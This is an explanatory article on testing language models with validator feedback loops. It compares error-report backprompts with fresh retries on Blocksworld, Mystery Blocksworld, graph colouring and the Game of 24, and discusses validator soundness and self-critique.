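# Testing language models with validator feedback: do they improve when told which constraints they broke?

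## What a validator loop is and how it is scored

Validator-feedback tests measure how well a language model solves a problem when a separate program checks each answer, reports the rules the answer breaks and lets the model try again. They suit problems with exact rules, such as finding a sequence of moves that puts blocks into a given order, making a timetable without clashes or writing a computer program that passes its tests. The first automated loop for planning dates from 2023 and used VAL, an existing plan validator, on plans for stacking blocks. Researchers later applied the design to travel plans, proofs and pencil puzzles. Most benchmarks instead use single-shot evaluation, which scores the model's only answer. Scores from a loop are harder to interpret because a model that succeeds on its fourth attempt may have used the error reports or may have benefited only from the extra attempts.

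### The parts of a loop

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. This is called sampling, and a setting named temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. At temperature zero it never does, so the same prompt should yield the same answer again. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that small code-writing models returned an identical program on every retry at temperature zero. This would have made a study of retries pointless, so Verma sampled all retries at 0.8.

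The context is all the text the model uses to predict the next token. In a validator loop, it contains the original prompt and any earlier attempts and messages the experimenter keeps. The loop does not retrain the model, so an error report can influence the next attempt only through the context.

The problems consist of choices and constraints on them. In graph colouring, the solver gives each point of a network (a vertex) one of a few colours, and no line (an edge) may join two vertices of the same colour. In a planning problem, the prompt describes a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. A valid plan respects every precondition and ends with the goal met. A program can easily check a proposed solution to either problem by going through the edges or carrying out the actions one by one, but finding a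 solution can be very hard.

A validator loop then runs as follows.

1. Put the problem and its rules into the prompt.
2. Sample an answer from the model.
3. Run the validator, a program outside the model, on the answer.
4. If the validator accepts, stop and return the answer.
5. If the attempts have run out, stop and count the problem as failed.
6. Otherwise write a backprompt, the message that returns the verdict and asks for a new attempt, and go back to step 2.

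Experiments implement this scheme differently. One difference is the feedback level, meaning how much the backprompt contains: only that the answer is wrong, the first error, all errors, or the errors plus a hint. Not all studies use this scale. *GraphInstruct* (2026), a benchmark in which models generate graphs to specification, uses three levels, in this order: a pass/fail verdict, the category of the failed constraint, and the exact expected and observed values.

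Validator loops also differ in whether past attempts stay in the prompt. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) kept the entire history of proposals and feedback, for up to 15 rounds. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) allowed 64 attempts at formal proofs and dropped the oldest from the prompt once the history passed about 24,500 characters. For one of its two models, that left roughly the last seven failures. Keeping past attempts can also lead models to repeat them. When Verma's models had their previous program in the prompt, 33 to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14% when they started afresh.

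Some validators can also save progress by identifying the checkpoint, the last state the model reached by valid moves before its first error, and letting the next attempt start there. The remaining problem is then shorter than the original, so the success rate can rise even if the error message doesn't help.

Finally, someone or something has to write the backprompt and certify the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) asks whether a person or a program does the prompting, who certifies the final answer, and whether the messages add knowledge about the problem or merely urge the model to try again. The worry is the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A person who knows the solution can unintentionally steer a guessing model towards it. An automatic validator removes this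 unconscious steering, but its messages can still add knowledge by giving away part of a solution.

### Soundness and the two kinds of error

A validator can go wrong by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. It is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. A few lines of code can check a graph colouring without making either error, and formal proof checkers are sound by design. Ordinary software tests are weaker because they try a program on only some inputs, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warns of both kinds of error.

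Wrong acceptances are the more serious problem for a loop, because further attempts cannot cure them. Suppose that each attempt at a problem is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that the validator accepts a wrong answer with probability f and rejects a right one with probability g. Among the answers that come out of the loop as accepted, the share that is right is

p(1 − g) / [p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f].

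The expression does not include the number of attempts, so the share is the same for five attempts as for five thousand. With p = 0.2, f = 0.05 and g = 0, it is 83%, and with p = 0.02 it drops to 29%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models resample programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then applied a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set and failed the second, and some, even with an unlimited budget, could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o.

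A wrong rejection is less harmful in plain resampling, since the model can produce another right answer later. In a loop with feedback, the model receives a backprompt to change something that was correct, and the score also understates what the model can do. Such errors are not rare in widely used tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of a benchmark of real software repairs. The auditors examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found tests that reject working solutions in at least 59.4% of them.

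Soundness guarantees that any answer the loop accepts is correct, but whether it accepts any depends on the model. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that the critics make the system sound, while its completeness depends on the model's ability to generate the relevant candidates. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a study of OpenAI's o1 models, likewise treats the quality of the generator as the limit on any system of this type.

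### A small example

An example graph has five vertices, A to E, and the edges A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–D and D–E. With three colours, there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to colour the vertices, and 12 of them are valid, so a random guess is right about one time in twenty.

Suppose the model proposes A red, B green, C green, D red, E red. Two edges break the rule: B–C, where both ends are green, and D–E, where both are red. These are the possible backprompts, with the number of colourings each would rule out for someone without the list of edges.

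| Feedback level | Backprompt | Colourings excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer is wrong | This colouring is not correct. Please try again. | 1 |
| First error | B and C share an edge and are both green. Please recolour. | 81 |
| All errors | B and C share an edge and are both green. D and E share an edge and are both red. Please recolour. | 135 |
| Errors plus a hint | The same two errors, and: C has red and green neighbours, so only blue is left for it. | All but 2, if A, B and D keep their colours |

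A corrected colouring is A red, B green, C blue, D red, E green. A model that receives the list of all errors and repairs exactly those can reach it in one step. With first-error feedback it needs at least two, because the clash between D and E appears in the message only after C has changed. A repair can also create a new error. For example, turning D green would fix the clash between D and E but make D clash with B. Messages in real tests are similar. In one of the 14-vertex graphs that Stechly and colleagues gave to GPT-4, the fullest backprompt listed three edges with the same colour at both ends, while the pass/fail version contained only a statement that the answer was incorrect and a request for another.

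The model could have worked out everything in the first three backprompts from the prompt, which already contains every edge, so the validator has only done the checking. In the hint, the validator has done some of the solving, so any success that follows is partly due to the validator. Both points also apply to larger cases.

### Measures and the fresh-retry control

Let a be the first-attempt accuracy, the share of problems that the model solves at once. Let r be the repair rate, the share of the initially failed problems that it solves within the allowed further attempts. Final accuracy is then

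a + (1 − a)r.

If a model solves 40 of 100 problems at the first attempt and 30 of the other 60 later, its first-attempt accuracy a is 0.4, its repair rate r is 0.5 and its final accuracy is 0.7. The 30-point gain can't all be credited to the feedback, because a model that samples at a temperature above zero would have solved some of those 60 problems if asked again without feedback.

The control for this is the fresh retry: a new attempt at the original prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts and no feedback. The validator still decides when to stop. Write r₀ for the repair rate under fresh retries. If both arms of the experiment start from the same first answers, the feedback gain is

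[a + (1 − a)r] − [a + (1 − a)r₀] = (1 − a)(r − r₀).

With r₀ = 0.4 in the example above, fresh retries reach 64%, and the feedback gain is 6 points instead of 30.

An experimenter cannot calculate r₀ from a and has to run the control. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts. If p is 0.2 for every problem, five attempts solve 67% of them. If p is 0.4 for half of the problems and zero for the rest, first-attempt accuracy is still 20%, but five attempts solve only 46%.

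The choice of baseline can change whether feedback appears to help. Verma's smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of 378 short programming tasks at the first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight retries with its failed program and the test output in the prompt. That is a gain of 12.2 points over the single-shot score, but 6.1 points lower than the 74.9% reached with fresh retries. These are very small models, and at seven billion parameters the two kinds of retry were statistically tied, so feedback should not be assumed to do worse than fresh retries in frontier systems. Larger models still need the control, since fresh retries with GPT-4 gave gains comparable to those from feedback on graph colouring and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24.

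The two arms should also use equal amounts of computation, which can be counted in more than one way. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, counted programs. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each once, it did 1.05 times as well as with the same number of independent samples; when it wrote two and repaired each ten times, it did 0.97 times as well. Counting attempts favours feedback because it ignores the extra length of prompts that include earlier attempts. In Li and Li's experiment with the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-27B, prompts containing failed proofs and error messages averaged about 9,100 tokens per attempt, compared with 115 for a fresh retry. After 64 attempts, the loop had solved 44.5% and fresh retries 62.8%, but there were only 11 problems and the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero. At an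 equal total of 200,000 tokens, the estimated gap widened to 25.9 points. When only generated tokens were counted, up to 20,000, the two were level.

A feedback gain near zero does not prove that the model ignored the error report. Li and Li tested the parts of the backprompt separately. Given four tries at each of 167 theorems, Qwen solved 45 with a bare instruction to produce a correct proof, 18 when the prompt also contained a failure notice and the model's own failed proof, and 40 when the compiler's error message was added to those. The message thus helped a model that could see its failed proof, mostly by flagging outdated syntax, but it only made up for the harm the failed proof had done. An error message from a different theorem helped much less (26 or 27 solved), which is fair evidence that the content of the right message mattered. Experiments that substitute or withhold the message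 therefore address a narrower question than the fresh-retry control does. *DeFAb* (2026), a dataset on forming scientific hypotheses, uses this narrower design, giving both arms one revision but only one arm the validator's account of what was wrong.

The repair rate also needs care, because it covers only the problems a model failed. Stronger models fail harder problems, so two models' repair rates refer to different sets of problems. Olausson and colleagues found that repair succeeds more often on easier tasks, as does resampling. A poor first prompt lowers a and leaves easy improvements for later rounds, so Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, ask that the first answer be the best the model can give with the information available. When a is close to 1, as it now is for frontier models on many of the older planning problems, r is calculated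 from only a few failures.

### Self-critique and hidden information

In self-critique, a language model takes the validator's place, often the same one that wrote the answer. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had the model write a plan, then go through it action by action, checking preconditions and writing down the resulting state. The plan and critique went back into the prompt until the model found no fault. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, accuracy on small block-stacking problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. VAL only scored the final plans, except in a separate comparison run where it supplied the feedback. Such a result measures how well the model checks plans together with how well it repairs them, and the experimenter controls neither kind of validator error.

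Self-correction is easy to confuse with a validator loop. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reserves the term "intrinsic self-correction" for loops without outside feedback, and criticizes some earlier studies for using the known answers to guide the process. A loop that stops as soon as the answer matches the key has a validator, even if it is called self-correction.

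Some interactive tests also hide facts that the model must find by asking questions. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses situation puzzles, which are short, odd stories that the model must explain. In one, a schoolboy knocks a man down and taunts him, and the man is delighted. The explanation is that the man is nearly thirty and the boy, who asked which class he was in, took him for a pupil. A language model acting as judge has the explanation and answers yes, no, both or irrelevant. The model being tested has 20 rounds, and each question or guess uses one. All six models tested scored 0% on the 46 puzzles when they couldn't ask questions, and the best, Gemini-3-flash, solved 30.4% when it could.

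Such a gain is real, but it comes from facts that were missing from the prompt. The colouring problem above is fully stated, so a perfect reasoner would solve it on the first attempt, but even a perfect reasoner has to ask questions to solve a situation puzzle. The mathematics task in the same benchmark falls between the two. The problem is fully stated, but the judge has a reference solution and confirms or denies intermediate claims, so its answers can reveal steps of the solution.

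### Planning and recall

Researchers often run these loops to find out whether a model reaches its answers by planning or recall. Planning means working out a solution from the stated rules. Recall means reproducing patterns from training, though not necessarily word for word. Kambhampati uses the term "approximate retrieval" for piecing together a likely continuation from remembered material. A correct answer looks the same either way, so planning and recall need to be defined by what each predicts.

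Experimenters can disguise a problem by replacing the names of its objects and actions while keeping its logical structure. For example, "stack" might become an arbitrary verb with the same preconditions and effects. A solver that works from the rules should do about as well on the disguised problem as on the original, as conventional planning programs do, while one that depends on familiar wording should do worse.

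If a model works from the rules, a backprompt that correctly identifies the broken rule should help more than one that says only "wrong" or gives an error message from another problem, because the model can work out what that rule requires of the rest of the solution. If the model relies on recall, extra attempts should help mainly by giving the validator more guesses to check, and the content of the backprompt should matter little.

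Either prediction could fail. Strange names may make a problem harder to read even for a solver that plans, and a model may have seen many error messages followed by corrections in training, which would let it respond to a validator's report by recall. A model that plans well and checks its work before answering might gain almost nothing from feedback, because the validator would seldom find errors to report.

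## Blocksworld plans checked by the VAL plan validator

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 feedback from VAL on what was wrong with its plans. They ran the tests between March and May 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. The scores are out of date, since frontier models now solve many problems of this kind on the first attempt, but later studies reused the problems and much of the design.

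### A planning problem in blocks

The study uses classical planning, in which only the planner's actions change the world and every action has a certain outcome. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action a has preconditions pre(a), a set of facts add(a) that it makes true, and a set del(a) that it makes false. If the state S contains all of pre(a), the action is allowed and leads to the state

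S′ = (S \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

In words, take the deleted facts out of S and put the added ones in.

Blocksworld is an old test domain for planning in which a hand moves coloured blocks, one at a time, between stacks on a table. A block is clear if the hand isn't holding it and nothing is on top of it.

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X | All three preconditions |
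| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | Both preconditions |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear | All three preconditions |

One problem starts with a single tower of blocks that are, from bottom to top, blue, orange, red and yellow. The goal is to have yellow on blue and red on yellow, and orange can end up anywhere. The shortest plan has ten actions: taking yellow, red and orange off in turn and putting each on the table, then moving yellow onto blue and red onto yellow. The last two moves must happen in that order because the hand can't lift yellow once red is on it.

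### What VAL reports

VAL simulates a plan action by action and checks the preconditions and the goal. It reads PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, so the experimenters used templates to translate GPT-4's English plans into PDDL. Howey, Long and Fox first wrote the program for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). By default, it reports only that a plan has failed. A more detailed setting explains which actions failed, and the most detailed lists the conditions that must become true. Its developers intended this advice for a human planner, who would revise the plan and submit it again, a role GPT-4 later took over.

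The advice lists conditions and leaves the choice of actions to the planner, but the same group also extended VAL to make simple repairs itself. *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) gives an example from planning for the Beagle 2 Mars lander, in which VAL added a missing step to focus the microscope because only one action could achieve the condition. A validator that makes such repairs does some of the planning. In the GPT-4 loop, VAL's messages contained only the first action that could not run and its unmet preconditions, or the unmet goals if every action could run.

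GPT-4's first plan for the four-block tower began by unstacking red from orange. VAL reported that step 1 had an unmet precondition, "the red block is clear", because yellow was on top of it. The second plan moved yellow first, but later put orange on red and then tried to pick red up. The third tried to unstack red from orange when orange was on red. The fourth put red on yellow too early and failed at step 9, where it tried to lift yellow. The sixth plan repeated the same nine steps. The seventh broke no preconditions but left red on orange and yellow on red, so VAL listed both goals as unmet. That arrangement was the goal of the worked example in the prompt.

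A transcript from Logistics, the study's second domain, shows a limit of first-error feedback. In this domain, trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. The problem began with an airplane and two packages at the same airport, and both packages had to go to the other city. GPT-4's first five plans all began by flying the empty airplane away, which had been the right first move in the worked example. That flight was the mistake, but it was legal, so each time VAL reported only a failure at step 2, where the plan called for loading a package in the wrong place. The sixth plan loaded the packages before the flight and was correct.

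### The Clever Hans objection

In other tests at the time, a person read the model's plan, pointed out flaws and asked for another. Valmeekam and colleagues object that such tests are prone to the Clever Hans effect, with the person doing the actual planning. In Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati argues that the person deserves the credit or blame for the resulting accuracy. He also doubts that the method is useful when the person doesn't know the answer and can't check it.

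The fourth plan for the tower shows how easily this could happen. The plan broke a rule at step 9, but the mistake was at step 7, where the hand picked up red instead of yellow. A person who can see the solution would probably ask about step 7, and even a neutral question about that step would reveal where the mistake is. VAL has no solution to compare the plan with. It computes its message from the plan and the rules, in the same way for every plan, and anyone can run it again and get the same message.

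This answers the part of the objection about hidden knowledge of the solution. But VAL still tracks the state for the model, which is a large part of planning, and determines when the attempts end. GPT-4 could keep submitting plans until one passed, without having to recognise a correct plan itself.

### How the disguise works

The third domain, Mystery Blocksworld, is Blocksworld with its actions and facts renamed. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A clear block is "province", a block on the table is "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", holding a block is "pain", and a block "craves" the one directly beneath it. The prompt gives all the rules in these terms. Drew McDermott, a planning researcher, introduced renamed domains like this into the planning competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs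 didn't depend on a particular domain.

The renaming σ gives each name a unique new name. An action a can be applied in a state S exactly when σ(a) can be applied in σ(S), and the resulting states also match under σ. A plan is therefore valid in Blocksworld exactly when its renamed version is valid in Mystery Blocksworld. A conventional planner compares symbols without using their English meanings, so it faces the same search in both domains. LPG, one such planner, needed an average of 15.8 search steps in each.

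The words in the disguised problems are misleading as well as unfamiliar, so the study also tested a version that used random strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with the misleading words and 12 of 600 with the random strings, so misleading meanings alone can't explain why the disguised problems are hard.

### First attempts by GPT-4 and by people

The main prompt gave the rules in English and one worked example. The Blocksworld problems had three to five blocks, and GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them, along with 14% of the Logistics problems and 4.3% of the disguised Mystery problems. Without the example, it did about as well on Blocksworld (35%, or 210 of 600) but solved only one Mystery problem. The example may have helped because GPT-4 could copy its form. Asking the model to write out the state before and after each action raised the Mystery score to 9% (54 of 600),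 more than chance would explain, but barely changed the Blocksworld score. GPT-4 therefore failed some of the Mystery problems because it lost track of the state.

Fifty people each tried one of the Blocksworld problems, with the same rules and a worked example. Of these, 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of the 39 plans were as short as possible. All 11 failures broke a precondition. Each person submitted one plan and got no report from VAL, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4's 34.3% before feedback. The study did not give people the disguised problems, which they might also have found much harder.

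### What the loop repaired

The experimenters ran the loop on 50 problems in each domain that GPT-4 had failed with the main prompt, allowing up to 15 rounds of feedback. The last column below applies the formula a + (1 − a)r to their results. It is an extrapolation, because the loop covered only 50 failures per domain, out of 394 in Blocksworld, 172 in Logistics and 574 in Mystery Blocksworld.

| Domain | Solved at first attempt | Repaired, out of 50 failures | Average rounds for repaired problems | Implied final accuracy |
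|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206 of 600 (34.3%) | 41 | 3.68 | 88% |
| Logistics | 28 of 200 (14%) | 35 | 3.31 | 74% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 26 of 600 (4.3%) | 5 | 7.0 | 14% |

For Blocksworld, the estimated final accuracy is 0.343 + 0.657 × 0.82 = 0.88. The study describes the 50 failures only as a subset of all failures. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the repair rate is about 69 to 90%, which puts final accuracy between 80 and 94%. The same calculation for Mystery Blocksworld gives a final accuracy of 8 to 25%, so the gap between the two domains would be far too large to come from sampling error.

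*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) supports the Blocksworld figure with a direct measurement. GPT-4 solved 40% of 100 new Blocksworld problems at the first attempt and 88% with feedback from VAL. When GPT-4 checked the plans itself instead, the final score was 55%, and it approved 38 of the 45 wrong plans. In a test on 50 problems, GPT-4 solved 37 when told only whether its plan was valid, and 43 when told either the first error or all of them. A difference of six problems could be chance, so much of the improvement may not have required a description of the error.

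Neither study compared feedback with fresh retries, so neither can measure the gain from feedback. Both ran GPT-4 at temperature zero, but any backprompt, even one that gives no details of the error, changes the context and can lead to a different plan. The 82% repair rate therefore combines the effect of VAL's information with the effect of extra guesses. Stechly and colleagues later added the fresh-retry control. On Blocksworld, they found 87% with first-error feedback and 68% with 15 fresh retries, but on Mystery Blocksworld the figures were 8% and 9%. The 2023 loop also used only one model, so it can't show whether a better planner would use the same messages differently.

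The low Mystery score has more than one possible cause. In the transcript from that domain, the goal was to put block c on block a, which would have taken four actions. GPT-4's sixth plan ended with those four actions, but it began with four others that put block b on a, which blocked the last move. VAL correctly reported that a wasn't "province". GPT-4 then declared the goal impossible in every remaining round, so 15 rounds of feedback produced only six plans. With fresh retries, the prompt would not have included its earlier claim that the goal was impossible.

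The prompt in that transcript also mistakenly lists "pain" among the facts that "overcome" makes true, where the study's description of the domain lists "province". Under the mistaken rule, stacking a block doesn't make it clear, so a solver that followed the prompt exactly would have no basis for placing another block on top of it. The mistake doesn't affect the four-action solution above, but it could have made some of the 50 problems harder than their Blocksworld originals if the other Mystery runs used the same wording.

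Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's successes probably came from matching patterns. GPT-4's first-attempt scores support this, although later models do much better on disguised problems. VAL's reports were just as exact in the disguised domain, but feeding them back to the model did not make up for the loss of familiar words.

### Wrong plans as starting points

A plan that fails can still be partly right. To test this, the study gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that repairs the flaws in a starting plan, called the seed, until the plan is valid. The study compared these seeds with an empty plan and with random plans of the same length.

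| Average search steps by LPG | Empty seed | Random seed | GPT-4's plan as seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.07 | 8.9 |
| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.39 | 51.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.45 | 16.09 |

Starting from GPT-4's plans instead of an empty seed shortened LPG's search by 44% in Blocksworld and 34% in Logistics, but not in the disguised domain. The Blocksworld figure overstates how much the failed plans helped, because about a third of the seeds were already valid. If the valid seeds needed no search, the failed ones averaged about 13.5 search steps, only slightly fewer than with an empty seed. LPG's finished plans were also longer when it started from GPT-4's plans, averaging 10.76 actions in Blocksworld instead of 8.45.

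Seeing a suggestion from GPT-4 did not measurably help people write Blocksworld plans. In a separate experiment, 39 of 49 people working alone wrote a valid plan, compared with 33 of 48 who saw a suggestion, and the difference was not statistically significant. Three of the people who saw a suggestion accepted a wrong one as correct, and two of them submitted it as their plan.

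## Graph colouring and the Game of 24: feedback compared with plain retries

The group behind the Blocksworld loop soon added the fresh-retry control that the earlier work lacked. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) compared feedback with fresh retries in graph colouring, and a 2025 paper by Stechly and colleagues extended the comparison to the Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Both studies tested GPT-4, the later one in its June 2023 version, so the scores describe an old model. In graph colouring, 15 fresh retries did as well as 15 rounds of feedback, but in Blocksworld they did clearly worse.

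### Problems and conditions

For graph colouring, the researchers generated 100 random graphs with 10 to 17 vertices and an average of 24 edges. The prompt listed every edge and gave the minimum number of colours needed. Even for graphs this small, a random colouring is rarely valid. One published example, with 14 vertices, 17 edges and three colours, has 4.8 million possible colourings, of which only 3,456 are valid, or about one in 1,400.

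In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with the basic arithmetic operations, using each number exactly once, to make 24. The test used problems 901 to 1,000 from an online list ordered from quickest to slowest for people to solve. SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, validated the answers by calculating the value of each expression. VAL checked the plans in the two planning domains.

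In the feedback conditions, GPT-4 received up to 15 backprompts per problem. Each included the full history of attempts and gave either the verdict alone, the first error or all errors. The Game of 24 had no all-errors version, because a wrong expression has only one wrong value to report. In the control condition, GPT-4 had 15 or 25 fresh retries per problem. Another condition used no validator and took the most common of 15 answers.

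In the 2023 experiments, the feedback loop ran at temperature zero and the 15 retries at temperature 1, because retries at zero would hardly have differed. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of feedback with that of temperature. The prompts also prevented GPT-4 from writing out any working before it answered. For the Game of 24 it had to write the answer first, and for graph colouring it had to list only the colours. This probably lowered the single-shot scores and left more room for later attempts to improve on them.

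### Results in the four domains

Each figure is the number of problems solved out of 100.

| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Feedback: only that the answer is wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Feedback: first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Feedback: all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
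| 15 fresh retries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh retries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

In graph colouring, feedback raised the number of solved problems from 16 with a single attempt to between 34 and 38, but 15 fresh retries solved 40. More detailed messages didn't help, and the decline from 38 to 34 is within chance. Taking the most common answer gained almost nothing in any domain, so the extra answers were useful only with a validator to pick out the right one. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound validator, and that the model mainly supplies ideas.

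In the Game of 24, feedback was 8 to 10 points ahead of the same number of retries, and retries caught up only when there were 25 of them. The paper's justification for allowing more retries is that they cost less. If every round of feedback adds about as much text as the original prompt, 15 rounds take 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 prompt lengths of input, compared with 15 for the same number of fresh retries. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method in which a search program asks GPT-4 for intermediate steps, had solved 74% of the same 100 problems. For about the same money, 150 fresh retries solved 70%.

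A Game of 24 transcript shows that a validator can be sound and still reject a right answer. The numbers were 1, 1, 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. GPT-4's third reply contained a correct expression, (6 / (1 / 4)) × 1, but put a sentence of explanation before it. The validator couldn't parse the reply and reported a malformed expression. GPT-4 then dropped one of the 1s, which made the answer wrong, and didn't succeed until its eighth attempt.

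### What GPT-4 did with the error messages

In 2023, Stechly and colleagues compared each backprompt with the next colouring and found that GPT-4 usually fixed the errors it was told about, so ignoring the messages does not explain the equal scores in graph colouring. When the message named one bad edge, GPT-4 gave its two ends different colours 94% of the time (1,004 of 1,066 cases). When the message listed all the bad edges, GPT-4 fixed 84% of them.

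However, the repairs were local, and changing a vertex's colour to fix one edge can easily cause a clash on another, since a vertex in these graphs has between three and four neighbours on average. The feedback identified the clash but not the colours that were still free. To use it well, GPT-4 had to check the vertex's other neighbours in the prompt and sometimes recolour them too.

The researchers also sent false messages that named a correct edge as an error. They report that GPT-4 "fixed" these edges just as often, 94% of the time, and take this as a sign that the model followed corrections blindly. But the ends of a correct edge already have different colours, so the count may include replies that left them alone, which would weaken this evidence.

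The self-critique runs are better evidence that the content of the feedback made little difference in graph colouring. GPT-4 wrote its own error reports in these runs, and many were false, but it still produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 runs. If a sound validator had decided when to stop, GPT-4 would have scored 40%, about the same as with accurate feedback or none.

### Why self-critique failed

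GPT-4 didn't recognise any of those 40 correct colourings. In 39 cases it reported clashes that did not exist and moved on to another answer. The other correct colouring was the last answer the loop allowed, so it counted as final, and the 2023 score was 1%. GPT-4 approved a colouring in only four runs, and all four colourings were wrong.

In a separate test, GPT-4 judged 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct. It rejected 113 of the correct ones and accepted 25 of the 382 wrong ones. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 76.4% for rejecting everything. A loop with such a judge rejects nearly every correct answer and continues until the attempts run out, usually ending on a wrong one. This explains how self-critique could reduce the score from 16% to 2%.

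Most of the false reports concerned edges that were not in the graph. Typically, GPT-4 picked two vertices of the same colour and wrote that an edge joined them. In the published transcript for the 14-vertex graph, its second colouring had only one clash, between vertices 3 and 11, and recolouring vertex 3 would have fixed it. GPT-4's critique missed this clash and listed three others, all on edges that don't exist, and its next colouring had two clashes.

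Many researchers had expected self-critique to work because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Stechly and colleagues reply that this argument is about computational difficulty, which should matter little to a model that works by approximate retrieval. GPT-4's results fit that view, but they may have a simpler explanation, because the prompts again asked for a verdict without any working.

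The 2025 study tested this by asking GPT-4 to check step by step, which removed the problem in only one of the four domains, the Game of 24. A check there takes one short calculation, and the accuracy of GPT-4's verdicts rose from 87% to 99%. The loop's score rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% reached with the external validator, though the checks used 17 times as many output tokens. In graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 71 of the 118 correct colourings, and the loop solved no problems. The Blocksworld result hardly changed, going from 55% to 53%.

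Self-critique helped newer models much more in Blocksworld. Besides the large gain with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Bohnet and colleagues report a rise from 68% to 89.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024. When Gemini critiqued each plan five times and the majority decided, the result came close to that of a loop with VAL. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. GPT-4's failure therefore doesn't establish a limit on language models in general, though these results don't extend to graph colouring.

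### The exception in Blocksworld

Results differed very little between the three feedback levels in three domains, but in Blocksworld GPT-4 solved 60 problems when told only that its plan was wrong and 87 when told the first error. The 2025 paper nevertheless describes its table as showing very little difference between the levels.

With 100 problems per domain, chance alone can shift a score by several points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The next table gives the feedback gain of first-error messages over 15 fresh retries. The intervals are calculated as if the two scores were independent, but both conditions used the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison would probably give narrower intervals.

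| Domain | Feedback gain, in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | +10 | −3 to +23 |
| Graph colouring | −3 | −16 to +10 |
| Blocksworld | +19 | +8 to +30 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | −1 | −9 to +7 |

Only the Blocksworld gain is clearly different from zero, and it remains significant after correcting for all 11 comparisons in the results table between a feedback condition and 15 retries. Even 25 retries reached only 72% in Blocksworld. The intervals are compatible with a real gain of 10 points in graph colouring, so the results don't show that feedback has no effect there. For the Game of 24, the best estimate is that feedback helped.

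In Blocksworld, the part of the backprompt that mattered was the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions. A history of failed plans with a bare verdict gave 60%, somewhat below fresh retries, although that difference could be chance. Self-critique gave 55%. In a separate test on 40 of its own plans that contained an impossible action, GPT-4 recognised this in 24 but never correctly reported the first such action and its unmet preconditions, so its critiques added little to a bare verdict. When VAL supplied these details, the score rose to 87%. The group's earlier test on 50 problems gave a similar result, with a smaller gap.

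One explanation is that VAL's messages contain more information than the colouring messages, because VAL tracks the state for the model, while a clash between two vertices can be found without tracking state. But this can't be the whole explanation, because VAL also tracks the state in Mystery Blocksworld, where the model solved 8% of problems with first-error feedback and 9% with fresh retries.

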